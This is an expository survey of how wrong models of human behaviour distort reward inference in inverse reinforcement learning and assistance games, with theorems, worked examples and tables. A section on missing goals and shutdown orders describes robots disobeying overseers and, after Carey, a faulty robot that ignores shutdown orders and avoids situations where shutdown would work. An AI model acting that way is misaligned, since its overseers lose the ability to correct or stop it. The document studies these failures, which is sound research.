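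The theorem also leaves out sampling noise. Hong and colleagues assume that the true reward is the best fit, under the true human model, to the data the machine sees. With a perfect model, their limit on the error in the inferred reward is therefore zero even after one observation, which is impossible with real data. The theorem covers bias but not variance, which was the main statistical reason to prefer a simple model.

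Log-concavity can fail even if the person has no psychological bias. In one of their examples, a person stands at the centre of a 3-by-3 grid, and going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. A machine that sees the person go up therefore has evidence for both low and high values of θ, so the curve has two peaks.

### Short-sighted and overconfident planners

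To apply their theorem to psychology, Hong and colleagues consider people who plan in a noisy-rational way but discount the future too heavily or have false beliefs about what their actions will do. If the model's discount factor is γ̃ and the person's is γ\*, the average divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)]

For false beliefs, the difference in discount factors is replaced by the largest total difference between the probabilities the person believes and those the model assumes, and the denominator becomes (1 − γ)².

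The upper bound on the divergence is proportional to the size of the bias, but it is very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and a discount factor of 0.98 in the model but 0.97 for the person, the bound is 500. A model that gave the five actions equal probability would never have a divergence above 1.6.

Hong and colleagues' simulations gave much better results than these formulas guarantee. A simulated person crosses an 8-by-4 grid with walls and lava, heading for either a distant goal with a reward of 3 or a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1. Moves go astray 30% of the time. The machine is given everything except the value of the goal, which it infers from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Simulated people who underestimate the risk of slipping head for the goal even when the route is dangerous, while short-sighted ones tend to stop at the waypoint. When the researchers increased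 each bias in turn on three layouts, the reward error grew at most in proportion to the divergence.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the machine had to infer the position of the landing pad. It saw 10,000 observations of simulated pilots who either misjudged the engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. Another test, using a model of ten human players, gave similar results. In all of these tests, the machine had to infer only one number.

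### When a closer model infers worse

Hong and colleagues conclude that, if their assumptions hold, refining the human model will "monotonically improve the accuracy of the learned reward". That doesn't follow from the theorem, which only sets an upper limit on the error, because the error can rise even as that limit falls.

Suppose that someone sets a thermostat to the temperature they want, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 degree. A crude model assumes no bias but overestimates the random error, at 2 degrees. A refined model gets the random error right, but it also assumes that people set thermostats half a degree higher than they want, which isn't true of this person. With unlimited data, the results are:

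| Assumed model | Divergence | Theorem's limit on squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude: too much noise, no bias | 0.32 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Refined: correct noise, imaginary bias | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both models are log-concave. Although the refined model is much closer to the person's behaviour, the machine that uses it infers a temperature half a degree too low, while the machine that uses the crude model infers the right one.

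The theorem guarantees that the error vanishes if a designer shrinks the divergence to zero while c stays fixed. The simulations resemble this case because they vary the strength of a single bias. Replacing a crude model with a psychologically richer one is different, because the two models may have unrelated errors.

### When one human model can stand in for another

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate treat a human model as a function f that turns a reward into behaviour. The person follows some other function g, so with unlimited data the machine sees g(R\*), where R\* is the true reward. It then looks for a reward R that would produce the same behaviour under f, so that f(R) = g(R\*). The model f is robust to g if every such R is equivalent to R\*. The definition also requires that f can produce every behaviour that g can, and that inference with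 f yields a reward equivalent to the true one when the person does follow f.

"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies, where a policy is a rule for how to act in every situation. A stricter standard is that they rank all policies in the same order. The ranking matters because a machine may not find the best policy, or may be unable to follow it. If its reward ranks policies in the same order as the person's, any change of policy that raises its reward is also an improvement for the person.

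Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when these changes, in any combination, turn one into the other:

- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping, which adds a bonus for reaching a situation and takes it back on leaving, with an adjustment for discounting.
- Redistributing reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average, like swapping a certain $5 for a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing.

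*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives results for three standard models. One of them, the maximum-entropy model, is related to the noisy-rational model, but in it people also allow for their own future mistakes. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train because they might miss one of several connections on a slightly faster route.

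| Assumed model | People whose best policies it recovers | People whose full ranking it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None, if the model is wrong at all | None |
| Noisy-rational | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Noisy-rational people, whatever their β |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | Maximum-entropy people, whatever their noise level |

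The noisy-rational model can recover the best policies whatever pattern people's mistakes follow, even if people are careful in some situations and careless in others, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other in every situation. This condition is exact, so the model gives no guarantee for someone who usually picks the worse option in some situation, as the overseer does with films late at night. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises the work as showing that a wrong human model almost always leads to a wrong reward. That is fair for the full ranking, but it overlooks how many people's best policies the noisy-rational model can recover.

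### Slightly wrong discount factors and beliefs

A wrong β doesn't change the ranking, but a wrong discount factor may. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a person can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way. Suppose the machine assumes a discount factor of 0.99, while the person's is 0.98. The machine has two candidate rewards, which are the same except that the second adds 990 for going to the stop and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it.

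At the machine's discount factor, these changes cancel, because 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. Both rewards predict the same behaviour, so the machine can't learn which is right from any amount of data. But at the person's discount factor, the second reward makes stopping 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10 units more attractive than the first does, which could change the best route. Bringing the discount factors closer together doesn't solve the problem, since larger bonuses and penalties would produce the same 10-unit difference.

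Errors about how the world works have a similar effect. Suppose that someone who steps right on a slippery grid is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward gives 1 for each of these landings. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so the person behaves the same way under either. A machine that assumes the grid isn't slippery will rate stepping right as good under the first reward and bad under the second.

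*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that a nearly correct discount factor may not give a nearly correct ranking. The 2022 paper had supposed that it would, and had proved only that the ranking might not be exactly right.

For this they needed a distance between rewards. The ordinary distance that Hong and colleagues use can mislead, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves the ranking alone. On the other hand, if all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs barely changes the numbers but turns the whole ranking upside down. Skalse and Abate use a measure called the STARC distance, which takes three steps:

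1. Replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Rescale both results to length 1.
3. Halve the ordinary distance between them.

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies alike and 1 if their rankings are opposite. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from following the wrong reward, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. EPIC, the most widely used alternative, can assign almost the maximum distance to two rewards that differ only by redistribution.

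No standard model can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards if the discount factor or the assumed workings of the world are wrong, however slightly. At 0.5, the two rewards, once rescaled, point 60 degrees apart. Skalse and Abate call this nearly orthogonal, but by their formula orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart. They conclude that reward inference is highly sensitive to mild errors, and that designers should use it cautiously, examine the rewards it produces and combine it with other sources of information.

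Another of their theorems applies to every human model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour. None of these models can guarantee a good inference when the person's behaviour differs slightly from the model's predictions. Suppose that someone values A at 0.01 more than B and, at β = 1, picks A 50.25% of the time. If the model is wrong by half a percentage point, the machine may infer that they prefer B by 0.01. The two rewards have opposite rankings, so their STARC distance is 1. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't help, because a large part of a reward may have no effect on the ranking.

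The distance of 1 seems to overstate how serious this example is, since the person loses only 0.01 on each choice. The squared error on Hong and colleagues' measure is 0.0004. But the mistake would matter for someone with a strong preference and a very low β, who would also choose almost evenly.

### Why the two groups disagree

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' work measures distance badly, assumes that only one reward fits the data best, and relies on log-concavity without establishing when to expect it. Hong and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this. They wrote that better measures of distance exist, and that relying on the theorem where log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone knowing.

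The objection about uniqueness seems the most important. Hong and colleagues treat the ambiguity of rewards as separate from errors in the human model, but the example with the stop shows that they interact. The ambiguity does harm only when the machine has the wrong discount factor, because under the right one the two rewards rank every policy alike.

The theorems are consistent with each other because strong log-concavity allows only one best-fitting reward, which excludes cases where two candidate rewards predict the same behaviour. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence in behaviour, and they need log-concavity to turn this into a bound on the reward error.

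This also helps explain why their simulations went well. The machine knew the whole reward except for one number, so it couldn't add large bonuses and penalties that cancelled out. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that restricting the candidate rewards can remove the counterexamples. For instance, if only one step earns a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But a restriction helps only if the true reward is still among the candidates, which it wasn't for the household robot that had no concept of keeping cups close to the table.

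Skalse and Abate also analyze the worst case. A model counts as not robust if it fails for a single pair of rewards, even if it works for almost all the others. They suggest studying how likely a large error is when the true reward comes from a known distribution. For an overseer with ordinary goals, such a study would be more informative than either group's theorems.

### Newer results

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, gives a more favourable guarantee under a strong condition. The person may depart from the maximum-entropy model, but a single reward close to the true one must explain their behaviour in every environment. The policy the machine derives then falls short by an error that shrinks with more data, plus an amount proportional to the person's own shortfall that remains however much data is collected.

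The condition covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal. It also covers a modestly wrong β, and the upper bound on the loss grows with the square of the mismatch. A wrong β causes some loss here because the machine's own policy is noisy, by an amount that depends on the scale of the inferred reward. The condition probably excludes most short-sighted people, since a reward that explains their behaviour in one environment may not explain it in another.

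Other recent guarantees don't cover people who depart from the assumed model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error from finite data and imperfect function-fitting, but only for people who follow the maximum-entropy model. For anyone else, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own.

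*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives some support to richer models. It proves a theorem about people who judge an AI system's behaviour by what they believe happened. The machine doesn't need to know exactly what they believe. If its model is broad enough to cover what they actually believe, and their choices are informative enough, it recovers the total reward of each course of events up to a constant, which doesn't affect any ranking. But a broader model makes learning harder, because the machine has to work out more unknowns from the choices.

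### Crude and rich models

None of these theorems compares a crude human model with a rich one, but they suggest when each is at risk of error. A rich model is at risk when the machine has to estimate the bias and the reward from the same behaviour. If its only data are night-time film choices, for example, it can't separate the pull from the preference, so the curvature c is zero and Hong and colleagues' theorem sets no limit on the error. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify both a person's reward and their biases.

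A crude model may infer the wrong reward when a bias is strong enough to reverse someone's usual choice. For sequences of behaviour, it also has to assume a discount factor and a description of the world, so it can get these wrong in the same ways as a richer model.

One-off comparisons, such as an annotator's choice between two chatbot answers, involve no discount factor, but the crude model can still fail. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers, a, b, c and d. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. No set of scores can produce this cycle under the Bradley–Terry model. If each pair is weighted by how often the chatbot would produce it, the average log-odds favour a and b over c and d, mainly because of the 98% preference for b over d. But the best-fitting scores put c and d slightly ahead on average. It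 isn't obvious which result is closer to what people want, since no single reward fits their choices.

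## A proof from assistance games that literal reading has the better worst case

A theorem by Milli and Dragan, unlike those above, directly compares a simpler human model, the literal person, with a richer one, the pedagogic person, who acts to teach the goal. The theorem covers any game in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff, including assistance games. That payoff can be the reward the robot later earns for the person or the accuracy of the robot's guess about the reward.

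### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan define two kinds of person and two kinds of robot, each in terms of the one before:

- H0 is the literal person. H0 usually follows the noisy-rational model, but the proof allows any starting behaviour.
- R0, the literal robot, is the best response to H0, so no other robot earns a higher payoff with H0.
- H1, the pedagogic person, is an improving response to R0, so H1 earns at least as much with R0 as H0 does.
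- R1, the pedagogic robot, is the best response to H1.

Write U(H, R) for the expected payoff when person H works with robot R. Then

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

and each step follows from one of the definitions:

1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to H1.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 is an improving response to R0.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best response to H0.

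The robot has to respond perfectly, but the person can be irrational in any way, as long as their teaching does no harm on average.

Some of the steps can be ties, as the paperclip game shows. Suppose the person's value for a paperclip is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a staple is worth 1 minus that value. A literal person makes two of whichever item they prefer, and the literal robot then makes 90 more of it. A person who teaches chooses the best response to this robot, which is to make one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 0.446 and 0.554. On seeing one of each, the literal robot concludes that the value is exactly 0.5 and the pedagogic robot concludes only that it is somewhere in that range, but both make 50 of each. With either robot, the average payoff is 69.27 if the person teaches and 69.00 if they don't, so misreading the person doesn't lower the payoff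 in this game.

The second step is the one most likely to fail with real people, because they may try to teach and do it badly. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests that people could find it easier to give near-optimal demonstrations than to teach optimally, which also requires them to think about how the robot learns.

 

*Teaching is a Process* (2026) cites evidence that the mismatch between how people teach and how robots learn is systematic, so it may not average out. In a map simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, a literal robot learned more from a route that visited both of the most rewarding places than from the most efficient route, which visited only one. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a similar benefit when people deliberately make their demonstrations informative. Milli and Dragan also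 tested the whole ranking on data from human demonstrators.

### Walking on the grass

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and has to learn from one demonstration whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, the literal person takes each surface half the time, while the pedagogic person always takes the grass, because that shows the robot that grass is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

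Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden and sees someone take the pavement. The literal robot gives this choice a probability of 1 if grass is forbidden and 1/2 if it is allowed, so its probability that grass is forbidden becomes 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. The pedagogic robot assumes nobody would take the pavement if grass were allowed, so it becomes certain that grass is forbidden.

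If a literal person happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic robot is certain of something false. More evidence of the same kind can't correct it, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. The literal robot also thinks the wrong answer is more likely, but it still gives the truth a probability of 1/3.

Both robots guess "forbidden" after pavement and "allowed" after grass, so they are right equally often: always with a pedagogic person and 75% of the time with a literal one. Their log losses differ, and the difference depends heavily on how certain the pedagogic robot is. Milli and Dragan's equations also describe a milder teacher, who chooses each demonstration with probability proportional to the literal robot's resulting belief in the truth. When grass is allowed, walking on it would raise that belief to 1 and taking the pavement would lower it to 1/3, so this teacher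 walks on the grass three times out of four. When a robot that assumes a mild teacher sees someone take the pavement, it becomes 80% sure that grass is forbidden.

| Robot | Belief in "forbidden" after pavement | Average log loss, person who always teaches | Average log loss, literal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 67% | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Assumes a mild teacher | 80% | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Assumes a person who always teaches | 100% | 0 | Infinite |

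When people are literal, the robot that assumes a mild teacher does only slightly worse than the literal robot. If more than 29% of people always teach and the rest are literal, it does better overall. Most of the danger in this example therefore comes from leaving no room for error, which a designer can avoid while still assuming that people teach.

### What the ranking proves

The literal robot's lowest payoff is U(H0, R0) and the pedagogic robot's is U(H0, R1). By the third step, U(H0, R0) is at least as high as U(H0, R1). A designer who has no idea which kind of person the robot will meet, and who mainly wants the lowest payoff to be as high as possible, should choose the literal robot.

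Milli and Dragan also conclude that misspecification is worse in one direction, because U(H1, R0) is at least as high as U(H0, R1). But this comparison changes the person as well as the robot. A pedagogic person is easier to learn from, so even a robot that misreads them may do well. Designers choose only the robot, and for that choice two losses matter:

- U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0), the loss from taking a pedagogic person literally
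- U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1), the loss from treating a literal person as a teacher

Under the ranking, neither loss can be negative, but either can be the larger one. For example, payoffs of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45 fit the ranking. With these payoffs, taking a pedagogic person literally lowers the payoff by 0.5, while treating a literal person as pedagogic lowers it by only 0.05. If a share p of people is pedagogic, the pedagogic robot has the higher expected payoff when 0.5p > 0.05(1 − p), that is, when more than 1 person in 11 is pedagogic.

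The worst case can also be a poor guide by itself. H0 can be any behaviour, so the proof still works if H0 acts at random. The best response is then to ignore H0, so R0 learns nothing from anybody. Someone who pursues the goal does at least as well with R0 as someone who acts at random, so they qualify as H1, and the robot that reads them literally becomes R1. The ranking therefore gives the better worst case to R0, the robot that ignores everybody. Few designers would want that robot, because few overseers act at random. The case for the literal robot likewise depends on how common literal people are.

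### The case for assuming that people teach

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* gives an example in which the person wants soup but the robot initially believes they want salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. At the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. The pedagogic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added it, and switches to soup. The literal robot sees the same actions but fails to work out the goal, because it assumes the person acts as if the robot already knew the goal.

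With four possible recipes and a simulated person at β = 5, the pedagogic pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time and the literal pair 46%. At β = 1 the figures were 29% and 24%, so teaching helps little if the person is very erratic. Each robot was paired with a person who behaves as its model predicts, so these comparisons measure the gap between U(H1, R1) and U(H0, R0) but not the loss from a mismatch.

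*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) includes mismatched pairs, which first required making assistance games easier to solve. Earlier methods searched over every rule a person could follow for turning a desired recipe into an action. With four actions and four recipes, there are 4⁴, or 256, such rules. The person knows which recipe they want, so once the robot's plan is fixed, a program can calculate their best action for each recipe directly. On a problem with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11.

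Malik and colleagues then paired four simulated people with four robots, using three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the share of games in which each pair made the right dish.

| Robot's model of the person | Pedagogic, optimal person | Pedagogic, noisy person | Literal, optimal person | Literal, noisy person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, optimal | 100% | 96.1% | 74.3% | 35.7% | 76.5% |
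| Pedagogic, noisy | 100% | 96.9% | 68.6% | 40.9% | 76.6% |
| Literal, optimal | 100% | 97.2% | 69.8% | 37.8% | 76.2% |
| Literal, noisy | 75.4% | 75.2% | 66.7% | 48.4% | 66.4% |

When people are noisy and robots expect noise, the payoffs are 0.969, 0.752, 0.484 and 0.409, in the order of the ranking. Taking a pedagogic person literally lowers the payoff by 0.217, about three times the 0.075 lost by treating a literal person as pedagogic. On these figures, the pedagogic robot is the better choice if more than about a quarter of people are pedagogic.

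The other rows weaken the case for pedagogic reading, though. A literal robot that assumes optimal behaviour did just as well with pedagogic people as the pedagogic robots did, and its average is almost the same. The large gains came from having a person who teaches, and three of the four robots could make use of the teaching. The literal robot that expects noise has the best worst case of the four, at 48.4%, and also the lowest average. (One result is out of order: literal, optimal people did better with the robot that expects an optimal teacher than with the one that expects them. The theorem rules this out for exact best responses, so it is probably sampling error.)

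Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot on a computer. The pedagogic robot did clearly better when there were five possible recipes, but no better with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. The study is only weak evidence that people teach unprompted, because the researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, and ten of the 12 had technical backgrounds. However, many reported behaving much the same with both robots, and one said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

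### A goal the person cannot convey

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan with an example in which a literal robot leaves the person no way to correct it. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, with the person going first. The person wants either a tall shape, with one new block on top and one at the side, or a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side.

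Someone who wants the wide shape has to put their block at the side. A literal person who wants the tall shape may start with either position, so the literal robot considers a side block only twice as likely from someone who wants the wide shape as from someone who wants the tall one. If its initial probability for the wide shape is b, a side block raises it to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it thinks the person is. A robot that starts at 20% reaches at most 33%, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a side block, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person can't get the wide shape.

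The pedagogic robot expects someone who wants the tall shape to place the first block on top, because that would make a literal robot certain of the goal. So if the person places the first block on the side, the pedagogic robot concludes that they want the wide shape, whatever it believed before.

At b = 20%, the literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time with either kind of person. The pedagogic robot is right every time with pedagogic people but only 60% of the time with literal ones, because half of the literal people who want the tall shape happen to start at the side. These success rates fit Milli and Dragan's ranking. The pedagogic robot does better overall only if more than half of people are pedagogic.

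The picture changes if the goals are separated:

| Person | Literal robot succeeds | Pedagogic robot succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, wants tall | 100% | 100% |
| Literal, wants tall | 100% | 50% |
| Either kind, wants wide | 0% | 100% |

The literal robot now has the worse worst case. Milli and Dragan's ranking averages over goals, weighted by the robot's initial beliefs, so the literal robot can rank well even if it never serves a minority of people. If those beliefs are wrong and most people want the wide shape, the literal robot fails most of the time.

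Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that their method is optimal only when every goal has its own signal and signalling leaves the person no worse off. The paperclip game meets neither condition, because it has a continuous range of goals but only three possible signals, and making one of each item leaves the person worse off. In the block game, the pedagogic robot responds to every move, but when a literal person who wants the tall shape starts at the side, the robot responds to a message the person didn't mean to send.

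Two pedagogic partners can also misunderstand each other. In an example from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, a person asks a robot for a blue or a red object by pressing a blue or a red button. The opposite code, in which the blue button means the red object, works just as well if the person and the robot both use it. If they use different codes, the robot fetches the wrong object every time. People usually settle on the obvious code, but many tasks don't have one.

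A robot that doesn't know which kind of person it is dealing with can sometimes ask. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this with three language models released in 2025, which followed building instructions from two simulated speakers. Both speakers sometimes left out the colour or number of blocks. With one speaker, the missing detail always matched the previous structure. With the other, it matched in only 4 of 12 such instructions. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. The best policy is therefore to guess with the first speaker, which earns 10 points each time, and to ask the second, which earns 5 points, whereas guessing would lose an average of 3.3.

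None of the models did this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked the first speaker 8.5 and the second 9.5. In a separate test, all three models reported less confidence in their guesses with the second speaker, although the drop was tiny for Claude. Their confidence reflected the difference between the speakers, but they didn't use that difference to decide when to ask.

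### Obeying an overseer with the wrong noise level

A robot that misreads its overseer does less harm if it follows their orders anyway. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and may carry it out or do something else. If the robot models the overseer and the possible rewards correctly, acting on its average belief about the reward never does worse in expectation than always obeying. When the overseer makes mistakes, it does better than always obeying, but only because the robot sometimes disobeys.

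Suppose such a robot starts out thinking there is a 90% chance that option A is 2 units better than option B, and a 10% chance that B is 2 units better than A. The overseer then orders B.

| Assumed β | Belief that A is better after the order | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86% | A |
| 1 | 55% | A |
| 5 | 0.04% | B |

A low β, which assumes a noisier overseer, was the cautious choice for reward inference, but here it makes the robot give the order less weight and rely more on its own estimate of the reward. If the order is to stop, overestimating the overseer's noise may be more dangerous than underestimating it.

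Milli and colleagues prove that a cruder method avoids the problem. A robot that uses maximum likelihood has no prior belief about the reward, so if it can rescale its rewards freely, a wrong β doesn't change any of its actions. It also obeys the first order whenever at least one candidate reward would make that order the best choice. The theoretically optimal robot has neither property. The result supports a simpler way of estimating the reward, but it doesn't compare models of the overseer, because both robots use the same noisy-rational one.

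### Missing goals and shutdown orders

Simplifying the list of candidate rewards, by contrast, can make the robot disobey a reasonable order. Milli and colleagues describe a reward as a weighted sum of features, and consider three actions that score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. Suppose these are routes across a house, scored on time saved and battery saved. Whatever the weights, the middle route is never better than both of the others. If the overseer orders it because it avoids a freshly mopped floor, and the robot has no feature for wet floors, no candidate reward justifies the order and the robot won't follow it. With a third feature for wet floors, a candidate reward could justify the order.

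In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeys. Robots with superfluous features erred towards obedience but still eventually reached the highest possible payoff, because they learned from more orders to give irrelevant features almost no weight. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model of what people want.

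So a crude list of rewards can be dangerous in a setting where a crude human model is harmless. The comparison somewhat favors the human model, because the model's only mistake is a wrong noise level. A maximum-likelihood robot would still misjudge the overseer who chooses trashy films late at night, because that overseer errs consistently in one direction.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot first obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation. For each one, it infers a reward from that order alone and checks whether the order is the best choice under that reward. For a maximum-likelihood robot, it nearly always should be. If it often isn't, the robot's list of features is probably incomplete, and the robot keeps obeying from then on. In the simulations, this raised the payoff of robots with missing features and did not lower the payoff of the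 others in the long run.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that this test misses. A robot mistakes two different actions, one good and one bad, for a single action, and always performs the bad one. The overseer keeps ordering the good action, and the robot predicts every order correctly. Once the trial period ends, it performs the bad action indefinitely. For example, the robot never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

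In Carey's main example, a safe action earns 1 unit. A risky action earns 2 or loses 50, with equal probability, and only the overseer knows which. One robot in ten has a programming mistake that reverses a sign, so it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. This robot prefers the risky action in either case, so nothing it learns from the overseer will change its choice. It causes the loss in 5% of games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5 units. Since no game earns more than 2, the expected payoff is negative whatever the overseer does.

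A shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it when it expects to gain by carrying on. The earlier proofs that an uncertain robot will defer to people assume that its beliefs about the reward are correct, given what it has seen, but here the true reward isn't among the candidates. A perfect model of the human wouldn't help either, since the robot could learn exactly which case it was in and still choose the risky action.

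Carey shows that building robots to obey the shutdown order restores a payoff of 0.9, as long as they can't avoid the situation in which the order works. A faulty robot that can avoid that situation will do so. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too, and then nobody gains anything. Offering what the robot would have earned by continuing works if avoiding shutdown would leave it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding shutdown would leave it slightly better off. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that it still works when the reward, the robot's initial beliefs or its list of actions is wrong.

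A longer list of candidate rewards makes such failures less likely but may not remove them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a robot in an assistance game is uncertain about which reward the person has, but assumes that a single reward can describe what they want. If some human values have no common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, no list will contain a correct reward.

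## Simulated people with known biases

The proofs show what can go wrong when a machine has a false model of its overseer, but not how often it does or how badly. To measure that, researchers need people whose true rewards and biases they already know. Experimenters can't give a volunteer one bias and no others, so Chan and colleagues simulated people instead. Their results are the strongest evidence for richer models, although the crude model in their comparisons assumed very little noise.

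### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

A perfectly rational planner judges situations by the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of being in situation s, γ is the discount factor, and the sum weights each possible next situation s′ by the probability that action a leads to it. The equation defines each value in terms of the others, so a program starts with a guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

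Each bias changes one part of the equation:

| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Noise | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | The person raises each probability to the power n, then rescales |
| Optimism | The person multiplies each probability by exp(ω × the outcome's value), then rescales |
| Loss aversion | A gain of r feels like ln(1 + r), and a loss of r like −c · ln(1 + r) |
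| Attention to extremes | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) replaces the sum in brackets |
| Short-sightedness | γ is lower, or the program stops after h rounds |
| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)) replaces the sum in brackets |

Suppose a step on an icy grid goes where the person intended 80% of the time. With n = 2, the person plans as if the figure were 94%, which is an illusion of control. With n = 0.1, they plan as if it were 53%, so they underestimate their control.

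### Biases that reveal more than rationality does

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations gave a reward when left, and each reward had four possible values, making 64 possible combinations. The machine observed 3, 15 or 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly to infer the combination. If it had learned nothing, its log loss would have been ln 64, or about 4.16.

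When the machine knew the person's bias and its strength, a biased person could be more informative than a rational one. With 30 steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the machine inferred the reward better than from rational behaviour. Optimism with ω = 3.16 helped most, followed by n = 0.1 and noise with β = 10. These were the most favourable strengths tried, though, and many others made inference harder.

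This happens because rational people with different rewards often behave alike. In one of the paper's proofs, option B is worth nothing and option A is worth some whole number of units. A rational person always picks A, so the machine learns nothing about how much A is worth. A noisy-rational person with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if it is worth 1 unit, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. With enough observations, the machine can tell these values apart, but it must already know β because the choices depend only on β multiplied by the reward.

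Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator. The driver had to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the four candidate rewards differed only in how much weight they gave to speed. The simulated drivers planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the machine's model of each driver used the correct number.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss (1.386 if nothing learned) | Similarity of estimated reward to the true one | Score when driving by the estimate |
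|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead all merged between the two cars in much the same way, so the machine learned almost nothing from them. Short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The log losses suggest that the machine learned only whether a driver cared that much. A machine that could only tell one of the four rewards from the other three would have a log loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.824, and one that could only split them into two pairs would have a log loss of 0.693.

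The last two columns come from a second method, which returns a single estimate of the reward. Chan and colleagues started its search from the true reward, which makes the estimates look better than they would in practice. Even with this advantage, the method produced a poor estimate from the 7-step drivers. Acting on that estimate still earned 86% of the available score, because the best way to merge hardly depends on how much the driver cares about speed. The error would matter more on a different road. Chan and colleagues study the reward, rather than having the machine copy people, because machines have to act in new environments. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task.

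### When the crude model is worse than no inference

The noisy-rational model did badly when the machine applied it to people with other biases. With β = 10, its log loss could be higher than if the machine had ignored the person and kept its prior beliefs, in both the random problems and the driving task. Using the wrong model hurt inference much more than the biases did when the machine modelled them correctly.

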